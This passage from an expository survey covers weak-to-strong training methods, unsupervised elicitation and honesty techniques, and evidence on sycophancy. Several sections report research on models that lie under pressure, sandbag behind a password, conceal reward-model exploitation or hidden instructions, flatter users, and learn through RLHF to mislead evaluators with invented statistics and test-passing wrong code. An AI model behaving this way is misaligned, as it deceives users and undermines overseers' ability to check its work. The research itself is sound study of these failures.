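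The formula does not depend on whether the student or the supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor's "false" is correct and the student's 80% comes from a misconception it picked up in pretraining. A weight of 0.75 still cuts the pull of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.05. The confidence loss therefore relies on the student usually being right when the two disagree.

It also doesn't protect against mistakes the student has already copied. If the student shares the supervisor's wrong answer, h and w agree, and both terms make the student more confident in it. A mistake the student learns during the warm-up may therefore persist.

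This probably explains what happened when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. Average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks, but on most tasks the students used the easy way to predict the labels. A student that is good at predicting human raters might do the same.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) retested the confidence loss with a 14-billion-parameter student from the open Qwen family. The supervisors were GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the PGR on three question-answering datasets.

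| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The accuracy of the labels can't explain why the loss helped on SciQ and hurt on BoolQ, because GPT-2 was about 65% accurate on both. But plain finetuning had brought the student to 78% on SciQ and only 66% on BoolQ. The student therefore had few answers on BoolQ that were better than its supervisor's, and reinforcing its answers mostly reinforced mistakes. This interpretation rests on two datasets, but it fits how the loss works. The BoolQ result also shows that a large gap in size between student and supervisor doesn't guarantee a gain.

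One of the alternative losses that Lang, Huang and Li tested reverses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that it measures how far the supervisor's probabilities are from the student's instead of the other way round. It beat plain finetuning in all six cases, by 2 to 16 points of PGR. The loss is still lowest when the student matches the supervisor exactly, but its gradient is smaller when the student is confident. If the supervisor gives "true" 30% and the student gives it 80%, the gradient is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives it 95%, the gradient falls to 0.18, while that of cross-entropy rises to 0.65. Xu and colleagues use a related loss that combines ordinary and reversed cross-entropy according to how confident the supervisor is.

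### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and stop training early, hoping the student has learned the task but not yet the supervisor's mistakes. How long the student stays in that state depends on what it represents. The invented student from earlier has two features, the true answer and the supervisor's answer, and is trained by gradient descent in very small steps on labels that are 10% wrong. In this example, it represents the truth with strength 2.

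If the student represents the supervisor's answer with strength 1, it answers every item correctly until it has fitted the correct labels about 93% of the way, and then starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes. At strength 1.5, the error-free period is just over a quarter as long. At strength 1.8, there is no such period, because the student gives the supervisor's answer from the first step. Early stopping therefore works best against mistakes that the student learns slowly.

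It is also hard to time without true labels. Burns and colleagues tried several ways of restricting the student that don't require choosing a moment to stop:

- stronger penalties on large weights, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout);
- allowing only a simple, low-rank change to each layer (LoRA);
- averaging the student's weights over the course of training;
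- training a new final layer before the rest of the network, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

None of these methods gave a significant improvement. When the researchers added random errors to the weak labels, students matched the supervisor less closely, especially early on, but ended up no more accurate. The researchers did not fully tune these methods. They point out that their students were already bad at imitating the supervisor, and that regularization might matter more for a student that fits the weak labels easily.

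### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The supervisor labels data for a slightly stronger model, which then labels new data for an even stronger one, and so on until the final student. The hope is that people could align superhuman models in a similar way, by aligning a model slightly more capable than themselves and using it to help align the next.

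Burns and colleagues tested training through intermediate models on chess, where plain finetuning worked much better when the gap between supervisor and student was small than when it was large. They used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had leveled off with plain finetuning.

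An example with invented numbers shows why small steps can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models could solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct solutions. With a PGR of 0.4 at each step, the models solve 28%, 41% and 56%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly with a PGR of 0.05, that model solves only 23%.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap grew. But by the same arithmetic, bootstrapping should help even if PGR is 0.4 for every gap, since the direct route would then reach 44% rather than 56%. The calculation assumes that an intermediate student supervises as well as a model of equal accuracy trained on true labels. It may supervise worse, because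 the mistakes it passes on are those that a stronger model has already failed to correct, so they are likely to be systematic and easy to learn.

If the first model copied a misconception from its human supervisors, the labels for every later model would contain it too. New data at each step wouldn't help, because the previous model would label that data according to the same misconception.

### Consistency penalties

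Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties that the right answers should have and that developers can check without knowing the truth. Consistency is one. A simple penalty compares the student's probabilities for two wordings of the same question:

(p − p′)².

Other penalties could apply when the student's probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1, as in contrast-consistent search, or when its answers to related questions are inconsistent.

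These penalties rule out answers that change with the wording, but not a consistent false belief. An engineer who thinks a faulty program is correct will say that it works, deny that it has a bug, and expect it to pass its tests. A student that accurately predicts this engineer's answers satisfies all three checks.

Requiring the student to give the same answer to every wording of a question can help when the supervisor's mistakes depend on wording. If most of the supervisor's labels for a question are right, the student corrects the mistaken ones. If most are wrong, it also gets wrong the wordings that the supervisor labeled correctly.

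Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each input and added a loss term that penalized it for answering the two versions differently. They found no improvement on the language datasets they tried. One possible reason is that a strong pretrained model already gives similar answers to rephrased questions, so the penalty would have little effect.

### Training on the items the student is sure of

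Developers can also drop weak labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached about 70% to 80%.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* goes by the student's confidence instead. The method retrains the student on the items it is surest of, keeping the supervisor's labels but using a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

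(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, so labels that the student finds implausible count for less. In the example of the student at 80% "true" with a "false" label, p is 0.2, and a q of 0.7 reduces the pull from 0.80 to 0.26. Unlike the confidence loss, this loss never pushes the student away from the supervisor's label.

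Retraining improved accuracy on each of the study's four image datasets, with average relative gains of 4% to 12%. On Waterbirds, where a bird's species correlates with its background, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%.

The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn. When the misleading correlation was in the supervisor's own training data, most of the benefit came from selecting items. Using all items instead lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, whereas going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point or less. When the correlation was in the student's items, both parts mattered. These results may explain why Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from generalized cross-entropy alone.

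In the study's direct comparison on Waterbirds, retraining improved average accuracy more than the confidence loss did, by 5.2 percentage points when the student's items were skewed and 5.9 when the supervisor's data was. Subtracting these differences from the total gains implies that the confidence loss improved average accuracy by only about 1% to 2%. For the worst-performing group, the same subtraction gives gains of about 6% and 29%, so the confidence loss did help against these systematic mistakes.

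These results come only from image models. The researchers chose p's exponent and the share of items to keep by searching over several values, and where they needed validation data, they took it from the balanced test set. A developer with only weak labels would have no such set. Selection also worked because the supervisor had labeled almost all of the most confident items correctly. If the student shared a misconception with the supervisor, the most confident items could include the supervisor's mistakes.

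Lang, Huang and Li try to find out more directly what the student knows by training a classifier to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. When the student is likely to be right, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This method gave the highest PGR in all six of their comparisons, including 0.15 on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, where the confidence loss had done harm. Without the classifier, PGR with the Qwen supervisor fell from 0.45 to 0.21 on CosmosQA and by smaller amounts on the other datasets.

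The classifier learns from true labels on other datasets, so the method needs tasks that someone can grade. The researchers found that it carried over from science questions to reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, all of which people can grade. *Trust Functions* (2026), a more recent proposal of the same kind, uses a model's internal activations, rather than the confidence of its outputs, to decide which weak labels to trust when the data changes.

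A developer would still have to check whether any of these methods helped on a new task, and the BoolQ result shows that they don't always help. Weak labels can't always show this either way. Li and Cai demonstrated this with their two cases that look identical without true labels, and proved that any procedure without true labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two, no matter how many students it trains and compares.

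## Replacing or describing the supervisor's judgments

The methods in the previous section keep the supervisor's labels and change how closely the student has to fit them. Developers can also change the training data by keeping only the items the supervisor labels correctly, letting the student produce its own labels, or adding a description of the supervisor to each example.

### Training only on easy items

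People label easy questions more reliably than hard ones. If a student could learn a task from correctly labeled easy questions and then do well on hard ones, nobody would have to label the hard ones. Researchers call this kind of learning easy-to-hard generalization.

In the chess experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles with Elo ratings below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. (Chess sites use the same scale to rate players.) The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, but not to those above 2,000.

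The language-task experiments rated an item's difficulty by how large a model had to be to get it right consistently. Students were then trained only on correct labels, with the same number of items at every difficulty cutoff. Accuracy generally rose as the cutoff was raised to include harder items, so training only on easy items can limit accuracy even when every label is correct. Large models trained on easy items often still did well.

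Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* and report that later results are mixed. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models finetuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems in the same domain as models finetuned on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that this doesn't necessarily hold for language models that give answers, but can hold for reward models.

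Kordi and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models to estimate the difficulty of every question in six test sets. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 points higher. The study divided each test set into ten groups by difficulty, finetuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and sometimes the finetuned model did worse than the original.

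These results may be less discouraging for weak supervision than they look. In most of the test sets, difficulty for models was only weakly related to difficulty for people, and Kordi and colleagues think this partly explains why earlier studies were more optimistic. A developer would choose items that are easy for people, and many of these would be hard for models. The training groups were also small. Each group of grade-school math problems, for example, had only about 130 items, and the models were trained on each item five times.

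Correct labels on easy items still fit a student that learns the truth and one that learns to predict the supervisor equally well, and the second will repeat the supervisor's mistakes on hard items. Easy-to-hard training therefore assumes that the student represents correctness as a single concept across easy and hard items, and that this concept is more salient than human opinion. If another concept is more salient, the student may learn that one instead. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons, and it classified political claims by their leaning.

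Choosing questions that seem easy to label can also introduce mistakes. People are often confident in their misconceptions, so the supervisor may consistently get some of these questions wrong.

### Labels that the model can predict from one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which does not use the supervisor's labels. ICM searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model. Developers then finetune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

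ICM scores a set of labels in two ways. The first is mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label when its prompt contains all the other items with their labels:

P = Σ log Pr(label of item i | item i, all other labeled items).

Suppose there are four items. If the labels all follow one concept the model recognizes, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9, so P is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, P is about −2.77.

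Labeling every item "true" would also be easy to predict, so ICM counts contradictions as well. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A. With I as the number of contradictions, the total score is

U = αP − I,

where α is a weight that usually starts at 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so removing a contradiction is worth no more than raising P by 0.04. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

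1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, preferring unlabeled ones that have a logical connection to items with labels. The search can also return to a labeled item and correct an earlier mistake.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two items and keep the one with the best score.
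5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).

The setting T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at T = 10 and a 14% chance at T = 1. The search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels early on, and the labels change less later. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

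### How ICM compares with human labels

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 models. CCS is the probe method that also works without labels.

| Task | ICM | True labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |

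Wen and colleagues conclude from the last row that ICM does better than human supervision. But the correct answers for the Alpaca test came from a majority vote of four human raters, while the human training labels came from one rater per item. A model that predicted the average rater's choice would score perfectly on this test. ICM may have scored higher because its labels contain less of any one rater's noise, or because they better identify which reply is really better, and the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

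A task on which people do badly provides better evidence. The model has to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test items. ICM reached about 80%, which matched training on true labels. The true labels came from the bloggers' self-reports, so a model that predicted the annotators' answers would have scored about 60%. ICM evidently found something closer to the truth, at least on a question about which people have few firm opinions.

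Wen and colleagues also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons labeled by a version of ICM, and the other on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The scores came from a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they show quality only as measured by that model.

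Another test compared ICM's labels with true labels randomly flipped until both sets were equally accurate. The model did better when trained on ICM's labels, which is surprising because Burns and colleagues had found that students easily overcome random errors. But ICM's mistakes come from the model itself and may agree with its own understanding of the task, so they don't push it towards another concept. Training on them also gives the model no reason to correct them.

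### Poems about the sun

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and created pairs of poems in which exactly one did. The task was to pick the better poem in each pair, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem gave no clue to this preference, though a handful of labels would have revealed it. Anthropic also notes that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, because it needs many examples in one prompt.

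ICM would pick the wrong concept if labels based on that concept were easier to predict from one another. Suppose a model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.95 when they follow popular opinion. Popular opinion then scores about 5.4 higher on P and about 270 higher on U. Popular opinion can also be free of contradictions. The prompt favors the truth because it asks whether a claim is true, but this may not be enough.

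*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It proves that maximizing coherence is equivalent to preferring labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines which descriptions are short. Among methods that prefer short descriptions, using a pretrained model to measure length optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. This is a reason to use a pretrained model as the standard of simplicity, but it doesn't show that the truth has a shorter description than human opinion.

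### Bootstrapped prompting

Much simpler methods do almost as well as ICM on the same tasks. In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested one of them, bootstrapped prompting, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The model first labels some items without examples. The researchers put eight of these into a prompt, half labeled true and half false, and the model labels a new batch. They then use labels from that batch in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples.

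They also tried prompts whose examples had random labels. These prompts alone closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples, depending on the dataset. Examples show the model what the task is and what format to answer in, even if their labels are wrong. Combining bootstrapping with a rule against contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. Finetuning the model on labels from the combined method closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

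The models' ability to do these tasks was evidently easy to elicit, so ICM's success on them is weaker evidence of how well its search works than it first seemed. On the blog posts, the model was right about 75% of the time without any examples, compared with about 78% with many correct ones.

The advantage of true labels returned with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 items, models trained on true labels gained about 10 percentage points. Models that kept relabeling the data during training mostly gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM at this size. They infer that finetuning on so much correct data probably teaches the model something new.

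Researchers had trouble reproducing ICM's results, even after confirming their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 items. A developer without true labels would not have known to stop the search when accuracy peaked.

The strong result on TruthfulQA has another problem. The rule against contradictions grouped answers by their true labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule required the model to mark all four true or all four false, so recognizing one wrong answer let it reject the rest. This leak of label information probably explains only part of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the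 rule. Still, TruthfulQA was the table's most direct test of whether ICM avoids human misconceptions.

Bootstrapping relies on the model's first answers being mostly right, or at least pointing to the right concept. If those answers follow a popular misconception, they become the examples for the next round. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail when human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

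### Asking for the mistake during training

A developer who knows what is wrong with the labels can put that information in the prompt. In inoculation prompting, each training example includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and the developer leaves the instruction out at deployment. The developer hopes the model will learn to behave that way only when asked.

Suppose an engineer passes faulty code whenever its comments are tidy. The training prompt could tell the student to grade code like someone who is easily impressed by tidy comments. For faulty code with tidy comments, this instruction might raise the probability the student gives the label "correct" from 20% to 90%, cutting the loss from 2.3 bits to 0.15 bits. Because the instruction already accounts for most of the mistake, training would do little to change how the student grades code in general.

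This explanation predicts that inoculation will work better when the instruction produces the unwanted behavior before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation in 2025. The 2026 paper's own instructions often failed to bring out harmful behavior, possibly because the original model refused. Its researchers had to write ten versions of one instruction to find a better one, which asked the model to play a wicked advisor. For some traits, no instruction had much effect.

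The student still learns the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes an experiment that finetuned models on insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. During training, the prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The finetuned models rarely misbehaved when tested without that prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behavior, and prompts that mentioned writing code, even secure code, brought back some of it.

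Under weak supervision, inoculation depends on the developer being able to name the supervisor's mistake and on the student already connecting that description with the behavior. A developer who shares the supervisor's misconception can't name it. If the description is wrong, it won't help the student predict the faulty labels, and the student may learn the real bias as part of the task.

### Describing the evaluator

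Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. The description varies with the quality of the feedback, so the model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In their arithmetic experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, s, determined the reward:

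| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which was 0% at deployment. One control group trained without these descriptions, and another with descriptions shuffled so that they didn't match the rewards.

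| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with matching descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last three rows are averages over nine training runs that differed only in random seed. With matching descriptions, six runs learned to use the description and three kept agreeing with wrong answers. If the three failed runs stayed near 48% false agreement, the six successful ones must have averaged about 8%. The method therefore worked well or hardly at all, and a developer would need to know the correct answers to tell which had happened.

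The rewards also made the task easier than learning from a supervisor with a real misconception. If s was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so training without descriptions would have done little to favor either response. But the correct response earned more with evaluators whose s was below 1, about half of the total, and the descriptions identified these evaluators. The model only had to extend that behavior to a lower percentage. A supervisor who believes a false medical claim would never reward the truth about it, so the model would have no such pattern to extend.

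The news-writing experiment comes closer to that situation, because every training article was biased. Harris and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from strongly or moderately progressive and conservative points of view. At deployment, they prompted for an "unbiased" article, a description that had not appeared in training. They then gave each model requests from opposite political sides and measured how often it treated the two evenly.

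| Model | Even-handed responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with matching descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The untrained model was the most even-handed. Training on biased articles made it less so, and the descriptions undid a little under half of that loss. Harris and colleagues argue that the untrained model doesn't bear on their question, which is whether a model can learn from biased data without becoming biased. This is fair, but a developer would choose this training only if the articles also taught something useful, and the experiment didn't measure whether they did. Another Claude model did the scoring and may have given higher scores to writing that resembled its own.

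Evaluation-conditioned training assumes that the student knows how answers vary with the evaluator and can work out what a better evaluator would accept. The descriptions of evaluators must also be accurate. Comparing two evaluators cannot reveal a blind spot they share. Even given a description of a perfect evaluator, the student could report either what is true or what people imagine an excellent evaluator would say. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar objection to training on increasingly careful evaluators.

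### General training in honesty

A developer can also leave the task unchanged and train the model to be honest about something else. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) compared such methods on Claude models that give false answers in five settings. It didn't allow any method to use labels from those settings.

| Setting | Why the model gives false answers |
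|---|---|
| MASK | the prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie |
| Harm Pressure | the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose |
| Password Lock | it has learned to imitate a weaker model's math answers unless a password appears |
| Secret Side Constraint | it has learned to follow an encrypted instruction and deny doing so |
| Hidden goal | it has learned to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this |

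The best training method was ordinary finetuning on examples in which a model resists pressure to deceive, which raised the models' average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Some prompts told the model to play down dangerous faults in a customer's car, and the training response admitted to this instruction. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the rate to 65%. Finetuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the gain didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

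More elaborate methods, including adding an "honesty" direction to the model's activations and training a separate honest persona, did worse. Adding random noise to the activations helped only with Password Lock. Asking a model whether its own statements contained falsehoods detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82, and honesty finetuning raised this to 0.88. Linear probes for truth did so poorly in early tests that Wang and colleagues stopped working on them.

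Password Lock is the closest of the five to weak supervision, since the model learned to reproduce a less capable model's answers, including its mistakes. The best method recovered 58% of the model's performance with the password. Even without honesty training, the model could often recognize its mistakes when the researchers quoted them back (an AUROC of 0.87). But it had also learned from a stronger model's answers whenever the password appeared, so part of its training preserved its ability to answer correctly, as Alice's prompts did for the quirky models.

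Honesty training assumes that the model still represents what it believes separately from what it has learned to say, and that honesty about hidden instructions carries over to math or chemistry. All the main training examples were confessions, so a model might instead learn to confess whenever someone questions it. Most of the lie detectors flagged only about 5% of responses to ordinary requests, and some of those responses contained errors, so this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale.

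It's less clear what honesty training would do for a student that gives its supervisor's answer in every context. By asking again without the pressure to lie or with the password, Wang and colleagues confirmed that most of their models knew the correct answers. They made little effort to build models that maintain a falsehood when asked about it in a different way, and left such models to future work.

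## Sycophancy as evidence that models learn what raters believe

The models in the honesty tests gave false answers because researchers had prompted or trained them to. Deployed chat models also give false answers that nobody planned, often by agreeing with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model's answers match a person's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Since developers train chat models on human judgments, sycophancy might be a sign that these models have learned to predict what their raters believe. But a model can end up agreeing with people in several ways, some of which require no knowledge of people.

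### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal tea cures the flu, which it doesn't. A model might answer yes for any of the reasons below.

| Behavior | Example | What the model needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stated view | the user writes that the tea probably works | nothing beyond that sentence |
| Guessing an unstated view from cues | the user mentions distrusting doctors and taking many supplements | which beliefs usually go with these cues |
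| Producing what a rater would approve | raters tend to accept a confident answer that cites a study | how a rater would judge the answer |

A model can agree with a view stated in the prompt by copying it. To guess an unstated view or win a rater's approval, it needs some model of the person, though this may be as crude as a rule that raters like citations. The rater is often someone paid to compare replies rather than the user.

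If raters reward replies that agree with the user, a chat model may also simply learn to agree. It can then answer without modeling the rater.

### Early measurements

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models with questions from imaginary users who described their background and opinions, then asked which of two positions the model supported. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later test of OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no such agreement.

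Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using four kinds of request:

- The assistants praised an argument, poem or math solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They often abandoned correct answers when the user objected and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
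- They gave less accurate answers when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
- They discussed famous poems under the wrong poet's name if the user had used it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

In each case the user's view or objection was in the prompt. These results show that assistants defer to users, but they are weak evidence that the assistants had learned what raters believe.

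### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the crowdworkers' choice by adding up a weight for each feature. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

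Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But the formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that, at an optimization strength of 10, even a 56% preference for agreement would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 83% if the replies differed in nothing else. The crowdworkers also favored truthful replies, which would partly offset the advantage of agreeing with a false claim.

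Another experiment tested that conflict directly, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for comment. The researchers compared corrections with sycophantic replies written by a language model, choosing the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

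Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and they were not the users whose misconceptions the false reply agreed with. So when they chose that reply, it had probably persuaded them or matched what they already believed, rather than flattered them. A model of the rater would reproduce this kind of mistake.

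Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
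|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers, imagining they had written the request | 10.6% | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public site for comparing models | 8.6% | 14.2% | 23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators from five countries | 1.5% | 4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement thus came from cases where the user was right. A model could still overgeneralize from those cases and agree with everyone. The datasets also differ, so "what raters believe" depends on the raters and their instructions. A model that predicted Chatbot Arena voters would make different mistakes from one that predicted Community Alignment annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the labels without training models on them, so they did not measure how much sycophancy each dataset causes.

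The rater may also be another model. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write rules for a judge to grade replies on values such as supportiveness. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models with rules that emphasized one of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to follow the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, wrongful agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

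### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that training on approval can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary RLHF methods on each of two tasks, without instructing it to mislead anyone, and compared it with the same model before RLHF.

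In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The other task was programming. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

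They then hired 35 people to judge the answers to the reading questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
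| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In programming, approval and raters' errors rose by almost the same amount. Accepting another program raises approval, but it raises errors if the program is wrong and lowers them if it is correct. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

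The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The reward seems to matter, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

After RLHF, the reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Both models produced what a rater would approve, but they may not have needed to model the rater in much detail to do so. The programming reward never involved a person, and a program that handles only simple cases will satisfy any evaluator who tests only those cases.

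The experiment also doesn't show that the models knew the right answers. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to detect wrong programs from the RLHF model's activations, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code after a trigger. The RLHF model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the probe may have missed the representation. If the model didn't know its programs were wrong, RLHF taught it to present its mistakes persuasively, not to replace a truth it knew with a rater's belief.

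### The GPT-4o update

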